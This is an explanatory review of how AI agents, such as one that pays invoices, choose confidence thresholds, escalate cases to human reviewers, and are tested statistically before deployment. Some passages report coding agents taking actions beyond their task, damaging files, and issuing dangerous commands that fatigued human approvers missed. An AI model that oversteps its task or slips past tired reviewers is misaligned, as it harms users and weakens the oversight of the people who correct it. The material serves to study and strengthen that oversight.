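This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A 75% target requires a penalty of 3 points, and a 90% target requires a penalty of 9. The same idea can apply to agents if "ask the clerk" replaces "I don't know". A 75% target then matches the earlier case in which an error costs four times as much as a review.

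In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. With the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

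The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered plain accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Under the stated rules, including the one without a penalty, a version of this method improved every model's score.

### Training a model to follow a target

Developers can use the same penalties in training, with the target written into the prompt. An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a step in a common training method. For each question, the method generates several answers, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation.

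Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. With a 1-point penalty, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. With a 9-point penalty, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, but the results are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a 50% target and a 90% target. Only groups that include right answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve some of that difference, and such groups were rare.

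He and colleagues removed the division, so the second case gives +5 and −5. The large penalties at high targets could then dominate training, so they scaled down both the rewards and the penalties for those targets as training went on. Because both shrink in the same proportion, this doesn't change when answering is the better choice.

The resulting model, based on the small Qwen3-4B, adjusted to the target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. At the 90% target, 19% of its answers were still wrong, almost twice the 10% the prompt allowed. An invoice company using such a model would have to test which number in the prompt produces the accuracy it needs.

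## Do human reviewers make good use of labels and escalated cases?

When an error costs $300, escalating an invoice saves money only if the clerk's accuracy on it is more than two percentage points higher than the agent's. But bad scans and missing terms may be as hard for the clerk as for the agent.

### Cases that are hard for both

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how well people judge cases that an AI defers to them. An AI model decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal, and deferred about 1% of them to people. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time on photographs in general. The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 other people. Without any information about the AI, these people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for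 guessing.

People did worse on the photographs the model got wrong, scoring 50.5% on those and 66.3% on the ones it got right. The researchers had chosen the 80 photographs so that the model was right on half. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, and people would have scored about 60% if the sample had matched that proportion. For invoices where an error costs $300, that gain of about two points would barely cover the cost of review.

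Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing them the AI's guess lowered their accuracy. When they saw only the guess and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Accepting a machine's suggestion too readily is called automation bias.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found the same bias among 259 clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for three possible causes. An AI rated how likely each cause was. For some clinicians, the software replaced the wrong ratings with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the causes the AI had mostly got wrong:

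| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's ratings | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that it deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong ratings prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Similarly, a clerk who sees an invoice with a verified total, a verified account and an empty due date could assume that the invoice has no due date.

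### What people conclude from a missing label

Warnings on some items can make the unmarked ones look more reliable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) asked 5,271 people to rate 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 for accuracy in the group without warnings. In the other group, false headlines with a warning scored 0.187 and those without one scored 0.229. The increase from 0.220 to 0.229 is small, but 21.5% of the people asked about the unmarked headlines thought fact-checkers had verified them.

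A second study used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The group that saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw the stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. This group was slightly less willing to share unstamped false headlines than the group that saw no stamps, because people could see that an unstamped headline had not been checked.

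Some of this extra trust is reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 values in the invoice pipeline are guesses. If the software marks 15 of them as inferred, only five of the 85 unmarked values are guesses, or 6%. If it marks only five, 15 of the 95 unmarked values are guesses, or 16%. In both cases the clerk sees only the warnings and can't tell how many guesses the software missed. The pipeline should therefore show a status for every value, including "verified" for those that passed a test and "unknown" where the labelling code failed.

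### Showing people the model's uncertainty

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Most saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and of low-confidence ones at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the arbitrary sign affected ratings as much as correctness did. However, the participants had no decision to make, and might have looked more closely if they had.

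Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they understood "confidence" in different ways. One took it to mean that the AI had already done the checking: "okay, you double-checked, you verified." A clerk who reads "due date: 90%" that way will skip the check that an inferred value needs, so a screen that shows the score should put the "inferred" label next to it.

More detail doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The participants could follow links or search the web before deciding:

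| Uncertainty shown for | Correct decisions | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. People checked less when they saw scores for each reasoning step, clicking a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical scores, which are often overconfident, so better calibrated scores might have helped more.

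Even good confidence scores may not help a reviewer who has the same weaknesses as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the AI's low-confidence cases. The invoice company can still use the score to choose which cases to escalate, whether or not the clerk sees it.

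### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they review more carefully when a decision requires judgment.

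Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed (about 5%), so a tester reviewing only what the checker had let through would have caught few additional dangerous commands.

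The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the checker. The 89% figure doesn't measure how often the checker blocks harmless commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a different set-up, in which people who had to approve an agent's actions allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task (40.3%).

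Many experienced users stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work. A clerk could supervise scheduled payments this way, but not instant transfers, because only scheduled payments leave time to cancel.

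### What an escalated case should contain

A request can be impossible to judge even for an attentive reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, usually because it showed a command instead of the command's effect. For an invoice, "Approve payment 20417?" would be just as useless. The clerk needs something like this:

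```
DECISION NEEDED   Enter the due date for this invoice.
Invoice           packaging supplier, 2 Nov 2026, 4,820.00 EUR
Gap               The invoice gives no due date. The agent has
                  found no payment terms later than September.
Sources           Invoices from June, August and September:
                  "Payment within 30 days"
                  Contract folder: not searched
Disputed value    2 December 2026
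Status            INFERRED from the earlier invoices
Other values      Total: VERIFIED against the invoice, 3 Nov
                  Bank account: VERIFIED against the register, 3 Nov
If wrong          Payment may be late. The date can be changed
                  until the payment leaves.
```

The clerk has to supply a date instead of approving the case, so a reflexive click can't finish it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where developers can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so the person can change its details. The last line shows whether the action can be undone, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests including in requests.

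Experiments support some of these elements better than others. For sources, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier controlled studies with mixed results.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Notice that the agent has stopped | Raised accuracy in the test by Bondi and colleagues; without further explanation, may have led clinicians to miss treatments in the one by Jabbour and colleagues |
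| Status of every value | Labelling both true and false headlines removed the implied truth effect for Pennycook and colleagues |
| Source | Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they offer weak support (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*) |
| Disputed value | Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy for Bondi and colleagues |
| Gap, decision needed, and whether it can be undone | Incident reports and practitioners' experience, but no direct experiment |

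The evidence suggests hiding the disputed value, but the clerk needs to know what the agent would have done. One solution is to hide the agent's date, 2 December, until the clerk has entered one, then show both if they differ. This should reduce automation bias, though Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other tasks. The source should appear as a quotation, as some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees requested, because people often don't open links.

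### How many cases one clerk can review

Raising the confidence threshold sends the clerk more cases, and raising it beyond some point lets more errors through. Suppose the company receives 40 invoices a day, four of which contain an error the agent has missed, and the clerk has two hours for reviews. At nine minutes each, the clerk can review 13 invoices.

- **Escalating 13.** If the 13 least certain invoices include three of the four errors, and the clerk catches 90% of the errors in them, the clerk stops 2.7 errors a day on average.
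- **Escalating all 40.** The clerk now has three minutes per invoice. If this lowers the share caught to 50%, the clerk stops only two of the four errors.

Escalating everything would be safer only if the clerk still caught more than 67.5% (2.7/4) of the errors with three minutes per case. The company would need to measure that before raising the threshold.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%:

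reliability after *n* cases = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, reliability is down to 60% after 45 cases. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them risky or hard to judge, and varied how many the software escalated:

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Risky actions let through at that share | Risky actions let through if all are escalated |
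|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation assumes that fatigue follows this formula, so it can't show how quickly real people tire. The failure rates are also high partly because the actions were difficult and the software that scored them was weak. But Anthropic's testers also became less reliable as requests accumulated, and most missed the dangerous command even at the start.

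If more invoices qualify for review than the clerk can handle, the company should rank them by how much a review is likely to save, which is (*h* − *p*) × *w*. If the clerk is right 98% of the time, reviewing an invoice with a 70% score and a $30 error cost saves an average of 0.28 × $30 = $8.40. Reviewing one with a 90% score and a $300 error cost saves an average of 0.08 × $300 = $24, so it should come first despite its higher score.

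The company can also check whether the clerk is still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the real cases and rotating reviewers between tasks. The company might add a dummy invoice with a wrong account number every few days, with payment disabled. If the clerk starts missing the errors, the company can send fewer cases or bring in a second reviewer.

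## How can a threshold be tested before the agent is deployed?

A company can test a threshold on past invoices before the agent pays a new one. It runs the agent on invoices whose correct payments it already knows, and saves each result with its confidence score. Software then works out what would have happened at different thresholds. The agent doesn't have to run again for each threshold, because the threshold only determines which finished results go to the clerk.

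Suppose the company does this with 1,000 invoices. The table shows how coverage (the share the agent handles alone) and selective risk (the error rate among those) change with the threshold. The last column assumes that the clerk gets 95% of the escalated invoices right:

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong payments | Selective risk | System reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 | 6.0% | 94.0% |
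| 80% | 90% | 27 | 3.0% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 70% | 7 | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| 99% | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 96.8% |

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% cuts selective risk from 3% to 1%, but the clerk has to review 300 invoices instead of 100.

System reliability is the share of all invoices that the agent and the clerk together get right:

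system reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

At a threshold of 95%, overall reliability is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.978, or 97.8%. The agent alone would reach 94% and the clerk alone 95%. Raising the threshold to 99% lowers overall reliability, because another 300 invoices move from the agent, which got 98.3% of them right, to the clerk, who gets 95% right.

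A less accurate clerk lowers the best threshold, as under the cost rule. If the clerk gets only 85% of the escalated invoices right, the best threshold in the table is 80%, which gives a reliability of 95.8%.

### The READY procedure

In September 2026, the data company Scale AI published a procedure for such tests called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe these steps:

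1. Define success. For an invoice, this could mean the right amount to the right account on time. It could also require that the agent looked the account up in the register.
2. Run the agent on representative cases and save the results.
3. Using only some of the cases, choose the cheapest threshold that meets the target for system reliability.
4. Freeze that threshold.
5. Test it on the remaining cases.

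The last step is needed because a threshold chosen for its good results on one set of cases probably did well there partly by luck. The test is also stricter than the target itself, because the threshold passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval reaches the target.

For example, a company that wants 97.5% reliability would choose the 95% threshold from the table. If the agent again accepts 700 of 1,000 new invoices and gets seven wrong, the estimated reliability is 97.8%. But seven errors in 700 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.9%, which puts the lower end of the estimate at 97.2%, so the threshold fails. With the same proportions in 10,000 invoices, the lower end would be 97.6% and the threshold would pass. If the company adjusts the threshold after a failure, it has to test the new one on new cases.

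### Two models with the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent's stated confidence served as the score. Half of the cases were for choosing thresholds and half for testing them, with a reliability target of 76%. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without review:

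| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated system reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower end of the range | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a company can't infer it from a ranking of models by accuracy.

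Chatrath and colleagues had no reviewers in their study and assumed that people would get 90% of the escalated cases right. When they assumed 80% instead, GPT-5.4 needed review in 68.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 41.6%. People can be far less accurate on deferred cases than on ordinary ones, as they were with the wildlife photographs, so a company should measure its reviewers' accuracy on its own escalated invoices.

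Both systems ended up well above 76%, so their review rates aren't the minimum needed to reach it. One reason is that the researchers chose each threshold to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, as a safety margin. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds passed the test with this margin and only 46% without it. The other reason is that the models used only certain confidence values, so review rates could change only in jumps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to review. Comparing GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 at the same estimated reliability avoids most of this problem. To reach 80% on the test cases, GPT-5.4 needed review in 29.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12.0%.

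When a run counted as successful only if the agent had made no serious procedural mistakes, the average review rate across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and the gap between the two models shrank to about five percentage points.

Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule that sent an answer to review if the agent called the case indeterminate or if the answer's confidence score was below a threshold. The rule needed slightly less review on average than the threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate answers were wrong more often, so the type of answer added information to the score. A company could test in the same way whether it is worthwhile to escalate every due date labeled as inferred.

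### How many cases are enough?

A low error rate takes many cases to establish, even if the agent makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* accepted cases is 0.98ⁿ. This falls just below 5% at 149 cases, so 149 accepted cases without an error support a rate below 2% at 95% confidence. One error raises the number considerably:

| Error rate to rule out | Accepted cases needed, no errors | Accepted cases needed, one error |
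|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Escalated cases don't count towards these numbers. At 70% coverage, the company has to check about 427 invoices to get 299 accepted ones.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Invoices from one supplier share a layout and payment terms, so if the agent misreads one, it will probably misread others. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this problem with software that judges whether agents completed their tasks. Agents often attempt the same task many times, and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* attempts at each task and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the number of cases shrinks to an effective number of:

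*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

In one collection, 512 attempts at 32 web tasks gave about as much information as 39 independent attempts. By the same formula, 300 invoices, 30 from each of ten suppliers, would give about as much information as 19 independent invoices if the correlation between invoices from the same supplier were 0.5.

On that collection, a standard method approved a threshold that let the software decide 98% of cases and was supposed to have a 5% chance of exceeding the permitted error rate. Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of whole tasks from the data, and the error rate exceeded the permitted rate in 17.5% of the samples. They couldn't reproduce the failure in simulations with a known error rate, so the evidence against the standard method comes mainly from this one collection.

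Their alternative approves a threshold only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all such samples. In simulations, its guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. But if the checked cases contain no errors, neither will any sample drawn from them, so the method would approve the threshold however few cases were checked. An invoice company with very few errors therefore also needs to meet the minimum numbers in the table, preferably counting suppliers as well as invoices.

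### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

READY chooses a threshold and then tests it, while other methods build a statistical guarantee into the choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) presents one such method, called CIC. The company lists the candidate thresholds in advance, and software calculates the highest selective risk compatible with the checked cases for each one. Among the thresholds whose calculated risk is below the target, the software picks the one with the most coverage.

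Testing more candidate thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so CIC divides the permitted chance of failure among them. With 20 candidates and 95% confidence overall, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence. Supporting the claim that a candidate's error rate is below 2% then takes 297 accepted cases without an error, compared with 149 if it were the only candidate.

The guarantee requires the checked and future cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix in no particular order. The scores don't have to be calibrated. If they rank cases poorly, CIC accepts fewer cases or reports that the target can't be met.

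Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with seven older open models on two sets of questions, and split each set at random 100 times. Without a threshold, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of the common-sense questions wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of its answers wrong. With a 10% target, it answered 87% and got 9.2% wrong. Vicuna-7B, which got 41% wrong without a threshold, never met the 5% target and met the 10% target in only 34 of the 100 splits.

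Vicuna-13B met the 5% target in only 14 splits, and its error rate on new questions in those splits averaged 5.5%. A weak model that passes once in many attempts has probably been lucky. The experiments also used every observed score as a candidate and skipped the division, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

### Conformal risk control

An older method limits the average loss instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary case with the worst possible result to the checked ones. If the agent would have paid *k* of *n* invoices wrongly at a given threshold, the company can use the lowest threshold for which:

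(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ target

With 999 checked invoices and a target of 1%, this method allows up to nine wrong payments. It also assumes exchangeable cases. Its guarantee is weaker than CIC's because it holds only on average over many possible sets of checked invoices, so the threshold from any one set may miss the target.

The 1% is also a share of all invoices, including those the agent doesn't pay. If the agent pays only 300 of the 999, nine wrong payments are 3% of what it pays. The original proof can't cover selective risk, which is the error rate among the payments the agent makes, because the proof requires a loss that never rises when the threshold does. If a higher threshold removes 20 correct payments from a group of 100 with two errors, selective risk rises from 2% to 2.5%.

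Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk. The company picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among accepted cases meets the target *α*. The guarantee then allows for some excess:

selective risk ≤ *α* + 2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × *K*/(*n* + 1)

*K* measures how unstable the choice of threshold is. It is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranked list of scores when one case is left out, averaged over possible data sets. With 999 invoices, a 1% target and a *K* of 2, the limit is 1.4%. The company has to estimate *K* by resampling its data, so the limit is also an estimate.

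A stricter guarantee can greatly reduce the share of cases an agent handles without escalating. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compared conformal risk control with a stricter method that limits the error rate among cases similar to the one at hand. On four question sets, conformal risk control acted on nearly all cases and made 18% to 82% of the permitted errors. The stricter method acted on 28% to 84% of cases and made 9% to 12% of the permitted errors. Both stayed within the limit, so the stricter method escalated many cases that it didn't need to escalate to meet the overall target.

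Some targets are impossible without many escalations. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share for an agent with an overall error rate of *μ*:

share escalated ≥ (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

An agent that gets 6% of invoices wrong has to escalate at least 5.1% of them to reach a 1% error rate on the rest, even if its scores identify every error. In the table of 1,000 invoices, it escalated 30%, and most of the difference comes from imperfect scores. Kotte tested 716 combinations of open model, data set, score and target, including tasks that extract names or fields from text. The best of three methods could guarantee the target in only 80 of them, mostly because the models' error rates were too high. All 80 then met the target on new data of the same kind.

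### What the tests miss

None of these guarantees hold once the inputs change. Kotte set thresholds on one data set and used them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A common remedy, which adjusts the threshold after each observed result, also failed in 14 of the 16. These were severe changes, since the models got 40% to 84% of the new cases wrong. With gradual changes, the same remedy reduced failures from 60% of settings to 4%. For the invoice company, acquiring a subsidiary with foreign suppliers would be a severe change, while a slow shift from scans to digital files would be a gradual one.

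A new model version also ends the guarantee, just as it can undo a recalibration. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| What changed | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Target, review cost or assumed reviewer accuracy | Recalculate from the saved results |
| Definition of success | Score the saved results again, if they contain the necessary information |
| Model, prompt, tools or type of invoice | Run the agent again and repeat the whole test |

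Rare but severe errors may not appear in the test cases. If one invoice in 5,000 is a skilful fake, a test on 1,000 invoices will probably contain none. An error rate also counts a $60 late fee and a $6,000 payment to a fraudster equally. READY can add a limit on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, but in a test of 375 cases that average is calculated from only about four. The company could plant 300 realistic fakes among the test invoices to measure what share of them the agent pays. It would still have to estimate from other records how often fakes arrive in practice.

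Replaying saved results works only if the clerk steps in at the end. If the agent asks for the packaging supplier's terms halfway through, the answer changes the due date, the payment run and the note in memory, and the saved run no longer shows what would have happened. The company must then rerun the agent with a real or simulated person answering its questions. READY allows for such tests, but Chatrath and colleagues haven't yet carried them out.

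### Auditing accepted cases after deployment

After deployment, the clerk sees the escalated invoices but not the ones the agent pays on its own. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking those, because a supplier is more likely to report a late payment than an overpayment. Chatrath and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring but do not specify a design. In a simple design, software picks accepted invoices at random and sends them to the clerk, who checks them against the documents without seeing the agent's values. For scheduled payments, the clerk can do this before the money is sent.

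Suppose the clerk audits 50 accepted invoices a month, which costs $300. The company has to decide how many errors should trigger an investigation:

| Errors that trigger an investigation | False alarm in a month at the usual 1% error rate | Detection in a month if the rate has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |
| 3 | 1% | 46% |

Two errors is a reasonable trigger here. It produces about one false alarm a year and will probably detect the rise within two months. While it investigates, the company can lower coverage by raising the threshold, or send every invoice of the affected type to the clerk.

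A company that checks its results every week and stops as soon as they look good has more than the stated 5% chance of being misled by luck. Kotte uses a test that allows repeated checks, based on imaginary bets against the claim that the error rate is at or above the target. The balance starts at 1. With a 2% target and the largest bet the method permits, each correct case raises the balance by 1% and each error cuts it by 49%. The test rejects the claim at 95% confidence once the balance reaches 20. That takes 302 correct cases in a row, compared with 149 for a test that allows only one check.

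A monitor built on this principle kept the error rate within the target in all 16 of Kotte's transfers, mainly by not acting when it couldn't establish that acting was safe. It needs the correct result for every case, including those the agent doesn't handle. Kotte proves that a method that gets results only for accepted cases can't guarantee the target under arbitrary changes, because it has to accept new kinds of case to find out whether they are safe. The invoice company gets results for all escalated invoices, which the clerk reviews, but for only a sample of the accepted ones. Its audit can therefore detect a problem but doesn't provide Kotte's guarantee.

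Random audits find few rare, expensive errors, so the company may also want to check some other accepted invoices, such as those with a large amount or a new supplier. It can rank them by expected saving, as it does when too many invoices qualify for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a similar ranking that also considers whether a reviewer could fix the error and what the review costs. In its test, when reviewers could check 20% of cases, this ranking reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by the chance of error alone. It did better on a second measure, which depends on the test's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix. The company should count the extra checks separately from the random ones so that they don't distort its estimate of the error rate.

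## Why do businesses struggle to set acceptable uncertainty in advance?

A procedure such as READY can show whether an agent meets a reliability target, but somebody has to choose the target first. The cost rule gave the invoice agent thresholds from 80% to 98%, depending on what an error costs, but software cannot determine which errors the managers are willing to accept. Risk managers call that willingness risk tolerance. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives.

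A tolerance is the error rate a business will accept, such as at most one wrong payment in a hundred. From that tolerance and a set of checked invoices, an engineer can work out a threshold, such as paying only when the agent's score is above 95%. A manager who has to name the threshold directly must guess both how many errors the company can bear and how the agent's scores relate to its errors.

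### What an error costs, and who pays

A company's past errors are a poor guide to the average cost of an error when a few errors cause most of the losses. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong payments cost the invoice company $30 each, and the remaining one goes to a fraudster and costs $6,000. The average is about $90, so if a review costs $6, the confidence threshold should be 93%. A company that has recorded only 50 errors has about a 60% chance of having seen no fraud among them. If it has seen none, it would estimate the average at $30 and set the threshold at 80%.

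Insurance may not cover the expensive cases. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found standard policies leave significant gaps for generative AI.

The costs also fall on different departments. Suppose a late payment costs $60: the accounts department pays a $10 fee, and the purchasing department spends $50 worth of time placating the supplier. Accounts also pays for the clerk, at $6 per review. If accounts counts only its own costs, its threshold is 1 − 6/10, or 40%, while the right threshold for the company is 1 − 6/60, or 90%. Purchasing pays nothing for reviews and would like the clerk to see every invoice. Each department is right about its own costs, so they won't agree on a percentage unless somebody adds up the costs for the whole company.

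This example is invented, and direct evidence on how departments bargain over AI errors is scarce. The best-documented parallel comes from software. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's engineers describe a standing conflict between product developers and operations staff. The company judged developers on how fast they released new features and operations staff on how rarely the service failed. NIST places the decision above individual departments, with the authorities that govern the organisation and set its overall policies.

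### The clerk's own error rate

A company that uses an AI agent to replace or assist a clerk could start from the clerk's error rate, but it may never have measured it. Managers can also be very wrong about their own staff. At an insurance company described in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), several underwriters independently set prices for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700.

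That audit shows that a company can run a process for years without knowing how consistent it is. It measured how much quotes differed rather than how wrong they were, though when two quotes differ that much, at least one must be far from correct. The figure also doesn't indicate how often clerks mistype an invoice total, because pricing a risk takes far more judgement than copying a number.

NIST lists comparison with a human baseline as one of the difficulties in measuring AI risk, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do the same tasks differently. For example, a tired clerk may skip a line but is unlikely to invent a station code, as an AI system might.

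Without a baseline, a company can't set the threshold precisely. When an error costs $300, the threshold is the clerk's accuracy minus two percentage points, so if the company knows only that its clerk is right between 90% and 99% of the time, the threshold could be anywhere from 88% to 97%. Managers may also hold the agent to a standard that nobody has met before. If the clerk gets 4% of invoices wrong, an agent that gets 2% wrong would halve the errors but fail a 1% target.

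### Putting the number on record

A written error tolerance shows that the company expected errors and decided to allow some of them. A customer's lawyer can quote it after something goes wrong, while a company that never wrote one down can say it aimed for no errors.

People do seem to punish this kind of calculation when lives are at stake. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) had participants judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the other needs. They judged even an administrator who chose the child more harshly if the decision was slow than if it was quick. When the choice was between two children, they judged the administrator more favourably for taking longer to decide.

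In another of their experiments, about fairness, participants set insurance premiums for neighbourhoods with different fire risks. When they learned that the riskier neighbourhoods had mostly Black residents, many participants, especially liberal ones, refused to use the risk figures.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about companies whose products had caused deaths. They tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save than when it had done no such analysis. Companies therefore have some reason to fear writing down a tolerable rate of deaths.

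None of these experiments involved late payments, AI or managers setting policy for their own firms. Few people would think it immoral to accept a 1% chance of a $30 late fee, so the finding probably applies more to hospitals, lenders and employers than to the invoice company. The claim that fear of blame keeps firms from stating acceptable error rates for their agents is an extrapolation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

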